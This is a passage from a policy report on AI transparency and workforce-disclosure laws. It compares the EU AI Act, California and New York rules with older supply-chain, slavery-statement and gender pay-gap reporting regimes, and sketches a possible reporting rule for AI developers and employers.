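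The rise in 2024 suggests that a public ranking can lead developers to publish information they already have. It probably can't do much to improve reporting on downstream impact, because developers would first have to find out about effects such as job losses among their customers' staff.

### What the law requires of developers

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers for two things, a description of their training data and an account of how they prevent disasters.

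| Law | What developers must disclose | What it covers on use and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, and a public summary of training data | The tasks a model is meant for, not what people do with it |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents, and the steps taken against large-scale risks | Risks to "society as a whole", without naming jobs |
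| California AB 2013 | A public summary of training data | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | A public safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious safety incidents | Intended uses and catastrophic harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | Catastrophic harm |

EU law comes closest to covering jobs. The AI Act defines a "systemic risk" partly by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a sudden loss of millions of jobs could arguably qualify. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. Most of them turn for detailed guidance to the EU's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people,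 and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company could add job losses to the risks it assesses, but it has no obvious reason to.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Half a million unfilled jobs spread over three years would not count, however much money people lost. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach. Neither act was meant to deal with ordinary economic effects.

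Disclosure rules for usage data could have the same problems as the existing rules for training data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three ways such laws can fall short. Lawmakers may ask for information that doesn't serve their purpose, regulators may be unable to check it, and companies may not change their conduct after disclosing it. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether their data includes copyrighted work. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her novel learns almost nothing from a yes. She can't find out by questioning the model either, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

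A law that required developers to report "use by sector" could fail in the same ways. If a developer truthfully reported that 8 percent of its API traffic came from finance, officials would still not know whether banks were replacing staff, and they could not check the figure without access to the traffic.

### The people who label the data

Many developers depend on workers who label training data, for instance by marking violent passages so that a model learns to avoid them. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for this. Developers could describe these workers in a modern slavery statement, but neither the British nor the Australian act mentions data work, so a developer could comply by writing only about chip factories and office cleaners. Shen and colleagues list the identity and pay of data workers among the things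 a developer could disclose. They cite laws that require information about how developers collected their data, but none that require information about these workers. They also point out that nobody can check a company's report of its labellers' pay by examining its model, so any challenge may have to come from the workers. In the 2024 Transparency Index, several companies said that they used no human labour to create their data. A company that buys data from a vendor might say the same in good faith without knowing who had worked on it.

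### Proposals to share usage data

Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who doubts New York's reporting bill, would prefer that the state work with developers. Several recent proposals would do something similar nationally, but they depend on the companies' agreement. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would encourage companies to share data on AI adoption, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, recommends more data-sharing agreements between AI developers and statistical agencies (EIG 2026). Brookings, another Washington think tank, has published a plan for an index that would combine official surveys with developers' usage data to track AI use by sector and region.

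The Brookings plan also calls for common standards for measuring use, which may be its most important proposal. Anthropic's published shares mostly count conversations, while OpenAI's count messages. A 20-message conversation in which a claims handler settles a claim counts once in Anthropic's method and could count 20 times in OpenAI's. Officials could not meaningfully add the two companies' figures together. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, made the same point about definitions to the Senate subcommittee, asking for standards "so that we compare apples to apples".

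Under a data-sharing agreement, a developer could give the Census Bureau a list of its business accounts, with the month each began and how much it used the model. The bureau could match the list to payroll records and compare those employers with similar ones that had no account, as in the comparison for the software company. Neither side has such a comparison now, and it would rely on recorded use instead of managers' survey answers. The match would be imperfect, because employees often use personal accounts at work and a software vendor's account may cover hundreds of employers that the list wouldn't name.

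Developers could reasonably object to making this compulsory. A list of customers and their usage would be valuable to competitors, and contracts may forbid sharing it. Users might also worry that the government could see their conversations, since people ask chatbots about their health and marriages. Both problems seem manageable, because statistical agencies already hold companies' payroll and sales figures under strict confidentiality laws, and they would need account totals, not conversations.

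Downloadable models are harder to deal with. If only developers that run their models for customers had to report, they would bear a burden that their rivals did not, and an employer that disliked the reporting could avoid being counted by downloading a model. This would be another case of diversion, which officials might mistake for a fall in the use of AI. They could estimate its size by continuing to survey employers about which models they use, including those on their own computers. The September 2026 Senate measure on AI companies would at least let the FTC enforce its disclosure rules, but no regulator can make developers of downloadable models report records that they don't have.

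## What the cases have in common and what carries over to AI

Nine of the cases have run long enough to show some results. The table leaves out the newest laws, such as Connecticut's layoff question and the EU's due diligence directive, because companies have hardly begun to comply with them.

| Case | What companies report | Who checks | Penalty | Who could act on the report | Companies' conduct | Conditions on the ground |
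|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US conflict minerals rule | Origin of four metals, and efforts to trace it | The SEC, with few independent audits | SEC action, which some filers no longer expect | Corporate customers, through smelters | More certified smelters, but many buyers left the region | Most studies find no fall in violence, and more around gold mines |
| California supply chain law | Efforts on five topics | Attorney General | Court order to comply | Campaigners, investors, shoppers who sue | More checks on suppliers, some suppliers dropped | Fewer recorded labour violations |
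| British slavery statements | Any steps taken, on optional topics | Nobody routinely | Court order, apparently never sought | Campaigners, investors | Little change that readers can see | Not measured |
| Australian slavery statements | Answers on set topics | Mostly campaigners, using a public register | Public naming | Campaigners, investors | Better reports, but most early promises unmet | Official review found no hard evidence of change |
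| French vigilance plans | Ranked risks, and a plan the company must carry out | Courts, when someone sues | Daily penalties, damages | Unions, campaign groups, victims | La Poste had to rewrite its plan | Six dismissed workers won €8,000 each |
| German Supply Chain Act | Risks and responses, until 2025 | A regulator | Fines of up to 2 percent of turnover | The regulator, people who complain | Most inspected companies followed the procedures | No figures |
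| New York City hiring audits | Selection rates by sex and race | City department, mostly after complaints | Up to $1,500 a day | Rejected applicants, lawyers, regulators | 18 of 391 employers published an audit | Not measured |
| New York State layoff form | Whether technology contributed | State labour department | None specific to the question | The same department | No employer named AI in the first year | Not measured |
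| AI developers' usage figures | Whatever they choose | Nobody outside the company | None | Researchers, officials | Not measured | Not measured |

The last column of the table, which matters most, is nearly empty. Researchers have used comparison groups to study conditions on the ground only for conflict minerals and the California law, and the results point in opposite directions. The table therefore can't show which design works best, but it supports a few modest patterns.

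Companies described their own routines more readily than facts they had to look for. Most of the California retailers posted a statement within ten days, while most conflict minerals filers still cannot name their metal's origin. Britain is an exception, because an estimated 40 percent of companies published nothing even though they knew what steps they had taken. New York City is another, since the developer of the hiring software probably had the data.

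Companies were more likely to change their conduct when the reader was a customer or investor they needed to keep. This was true of the smelters and, less certainly, of the suppliers of Californian companies. The British government is a very large customer, but its suppliers still wrote poor statements, perhaps because nobody used the statements to award contracts. In New York City the most powerful readers are lawyers for rejected job applicants, and employers responded by staying silent.

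Changes in conduct did not reliably help the people the law was meant to protect. Many buyers improved their reports by no longer buying from the Congo. California is the exception, at least if some suppliers improved and customers did not simply replace them. There is no clear link between penalties and results. Germany threatened some of the heaviest fines but has no figures on workers abroad, while the best measured result comes from California, where the state can at most obtain a court order.

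### A check against pay gap reporting

Britain's rule on gender pay gaps is a useful check on these patterns because it requires numbers that readers can compare. Since 2018, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish, on their own websites and a government one, the percentage gap between men's and women's hourly pay, the gap in bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. Employers risk an unlimited fine for failing to publish, but not for reporting a large gap. Before the rule, a third of the employers in a government survey had ever calculated their gap, and 3 percent had published it. By 2020 the authorities considered that every employer covered had complied.

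*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) compared people working at firms just above the 250-employee threshold with people at firms just below it. The gap in hourly pay had been 16 percent of men's pay, and the rule narrowed it by about 3 percentage points, or 19 percent, because men's pay grew 2.9 percent less than it otherwise would have. Women's pay did not measurably change.

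The 19 percent figure applies only to people who stayed at the same firm. When Blundell and colleagues included people joining and leaving, the gap narrowed less, and the change was no longer statistically significant. That fits *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), which found that the gap narrowed by only 0.41 percentage points between the first and second years of reporting, and only at firms with 250 to 499 staff.

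Denmark and Austria tried a version in which employers give pay figures to their staff but not to the public. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap in Denmark fell by 2 percentage points, or 13 percent, again mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) found no effect in Austria and could rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 points. Publicity may strengthen a reporting rule, but the Danish result shows that a rule can work without it.

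Pay gap reporting supports the first pattern, since employers complied when the figure came from their own payroll. Two design choices also make it easy to spot employers that fail to report: coverage depends on the number of staff, not on a manager's judgement, and all the reports are in one place. But firms may improve a published number in whatever way costs them least. The government hoped to improve women's position, but firms mostly narrowed the gap by slowing men's raises. An employer that has to publish its AI layoffs could similarly improve the figure by leaving posts unfilled.

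### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

There are counts of the reports made under the first AI reporting rules but no comparison-group studies of the rules' effects, so most of what follows is inferred from the older laws.

AI developers are few, like smelters, but they can't see whether a customer dismissed anyone, so questioning them can't replace questioning employers. The smelter comparison works better for facts about the software itself. A developer of hiring software may hold data on applicants to dozens of employers, and one good test of the product could serve all of them, as one audit of a smelter serves hundreds of manufacturers. A test on pooled data would still miss problems that arise at a single employer, such as any caused by the hotel chain interviewing only the top 20 applicants.

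Harm from AI falls mostly downstream, on an employer's own staff and job applicants. This may be the most encouraging difference from the older laws. A German regulator can't easily inspect a factory in Taiwan, but a New York labour inspector can visit the insurer in Albany. The insurer's claims handlers can read its report and know whether software now does their work, and they may have a union or a lawyer. No study has yet tested whether this makes employers more truthful, and New York's empty box suggests that it doesn't do so automatically.

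A more discouraging difference is that a piece of tin ore came from one mine, even if nobody can now say which, while a layoff can have several causes, and more investigation may not settle which one counts. Suppose the insurer would close its Albany office, with 170 staff, if it needed fewer than 120 people there. The lost client alone would cut the need to 110, and so would the AI software alone. If both happen, the office closes. One can say that AI eliminated no jobs, because the office would have closed without it, or that AI eliminated 170, because it was enough on its own to close the office. Both statements are true, so even an auditor with every document in the building could not choose between them.

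Employers also have more ways to avoid the rule than buyers of Congolese tin did. The insurer could call its layoffs a restructuring, wait for people to resign, or hire an outside firm that handles claims with AI and has no employees in Albany. At least one employer responded to New York City's hiring law by not using its software in the city, but nobody knows how common this kind of avoidance would be with layoffs. Even without a national reporting rule to avoid, service firms were already far more likely to cut hiring than to cut staff.

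Diversion would probably do less damage with AI than in the Congo, where miners lost their customers because of it. In AI reporting, it would mainly distort the figures. It could still hurt some workers, because those pressured to resign may lose the notice period, severance pay and unemployment benefit that come with a layoff.

Readers of a disclosure may also have no alternative to the company they dislike. Shen and colleagues point out that disclosure puts pressure on companies only if customers can switch, which is doubtful when every developer trains its models on much the same material. The same could happen with jobs. If all insurers automate their claims departments, a customer who dislikes one insurer's report gains little by switching to another.

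### A sketch of a reporting rule

The three faults that Shen and colleagues found in rules on AI training data also affect New York's layoff form. Officials could not tell from a ticked box which workers need retraining, nobody routinely checks the answers, and an honest employer gains nothing by ticking the box. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to give each disclosure one clear purpose, use a standard format and a single website, and design the reports for journalists, researchers and others who can interpret them. They also warn against requiring facts that nobody can verify.

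A rule along those lines might look like this:

| Who reports | What they report | What the public sees | Case behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Business accounts, and how much each uses the model | Totals by industry | Smelter lists |
| Developers | Where the people who label their data work, and what they earn | Each developer's answer | Slavery statements, which need not mention data work |
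| Developers of hiring software | Selection rates by sex and race | Each product's results | New York City audits |
| Employers that use hiring software | Which product they use, whatever weight they give it | Each employer's answer | The exemptions that New York employers claimed |
| Employers with 250 or more staff | Staff, hires and departures in each broad occupation | Each employer's yearly percentage changes | Pay gap reports |
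| Employers with 250 or more staff | Which tasks they use AI for, and since when | Totals by industry | New York Fed survey |
| Employers announcing a mass layoff | Which of the workers' tasks software now does, or that it does none | Each notice | New York's empty box |

Employers would not have to report how many jobs AI had eliminated, since even honest employers would count differently. A statistical agency would estimate the number from payroll records and employers' answers about AI. Layoff notices would still cover AI, but employers would answer questions about tasks, and a former employee could confirm or dispute those answers. The strongest objection to leaving the estimate to an agency is delay, because a good study might take two years and a town that has lost its call centre needs help sooner.

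Employers would probably object first to the cost. CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, from a group that represents heads of personnel, warns that New York's bill, which starts at 51 employees, would cover virtually every large employer with operations in the state. A threshold of 250 covers only 0.4 percent of firms in Britain, but those firms employ 40 percent of workers. *Gender Pay Disclosure and Firm Performance* (2026) found that sales grew 0.016 percentage points faster at British firms that had to report their pay gaps. That is £8,000 on sales of £50 million, which is best read as no effect. Sorting staff by occupation would take more work than calculating a pay gap, however. Many small employers have also adopted AI, and the agency would have to survey a sample of them.

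Publishing staff changes by company would give away some trade secrets. If the insurer's claims staff fell by 30 percent in a year while its business grew, a rival could guess that its software worked. British employers had similar worries about pay, and Blundell and colleagues suggest that the rule's company-wide percentages may have been a compromise with them. An AI rule could likewise use broad occupations, publish a year late and leave out groups of fewer than ten people, which would also protect individuals' privacy. Readers would learn less, however, because a broad category such as "office and administrative staff" could hide the loss of a whole claims department.

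Developers would have the strongest case for keeping their lists of business customers secret, so only the statistical agency would see them. But a developer that pays its data labellers decently has little to lose by saying so, although it may have to get the facts from a contractor, just as manufacturers had to ask their suppliers about smelters.

### Who checks, and what an omission costs

American food labels show that disclosures can be inaccurate when they are rarely checked. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The government later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency obtained only two court orders over misleading labels.

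Random checks require fairly few inspections, because a small sample can give a good estimate for the whole. If inspectors visited 100 of 10,000 reporting employers and found serious errors at 20, they could be fairly confident that between 12 and 28 percent of all the reports had serious errors. They would also reach employers that nobody had complained about, which New York City's department mostly failed to do. But checking paperwork would take inspectors away from unpaid wages and unsafe machines. A minister who dislikes the rule could also move the inspectors elsewhere, as happened in Germany. Letting unions sue would give some protection against this, but many American workplaces have no union.

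A disclosure law has to make silence more expensive than publishing the truth. Suppose the hotel chain thinks that publishing a poor audit would add a 5 percent risk of a $1 million discrimination settlement, an expected cost of $50,000. New York City could fine it at most about $547,500 for a year of silence, so the expected fine is larger only if the city catches at least about one in eleven silent employers. With two complaints in two years, the city probably caught far fewer. Lawmakers can raise the fine or, more cheaply, make silence easier to notice. Britain did both for pay gaps.

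Heavy fines for omissions can backfire. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Employers might similarly name AI in every layoff notice if they could be fined only for leaving it out. Inspectors would therefore need the power to penalise employers for wrongly naming AI as well as for omitting it. That would also make honest employers nervous, which is another reason to ask about tasks rather than the causes of layoffs.

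### Whether the government can compel the words

In the United States, the speech objection could defeat parts of such a rule before anyone filed a report. In November 2026, Governor Hochul vetoed the bill on AI accuracy warnings, partly on free speech grounds. Two of its sponsors had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, and some products, such as ChatGPT, already carry such a warning. But according to Campbell, trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, and Hochul objected that it would also have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. She called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges".

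A veto is a governor's judgement and doesn't settle the legal question. Figures that an employer files with a labour department look much safer from legal challenge than a warning on a product, since the court that struck down the conflict minerals label upheld the reports. The published answers are probably the part of the sketch most open to challenge. An employer could argue that publishing a list of tasks that software took over, under its own name, amounts to a confession. California's new heading, which makes an employer label its own notice a "technology displacement", seems even more vulnerable. A court might see the heading as a plain fact or as a label on a contested question.

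Hochul's other complaint, that the bill was one-size-fits-all, is easier to meet. A rule could set different requirements for developers, large employers and users of hiring software, though it would be longer and harder to explain. Clyde Vanel, who sponsored the vetoed bill in the Assembly, hopes to agree on a compromise with her in 2027.

New York may not need another law for much of this. If Hochul signs the AI Labor Information Act, the state's labour department will write the standard forms and could add its own reporting requirements, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026). The department could ask for staff numbers by occupation alongside the estimates of jobs lost to AI, then check after a year or two which was more informative.
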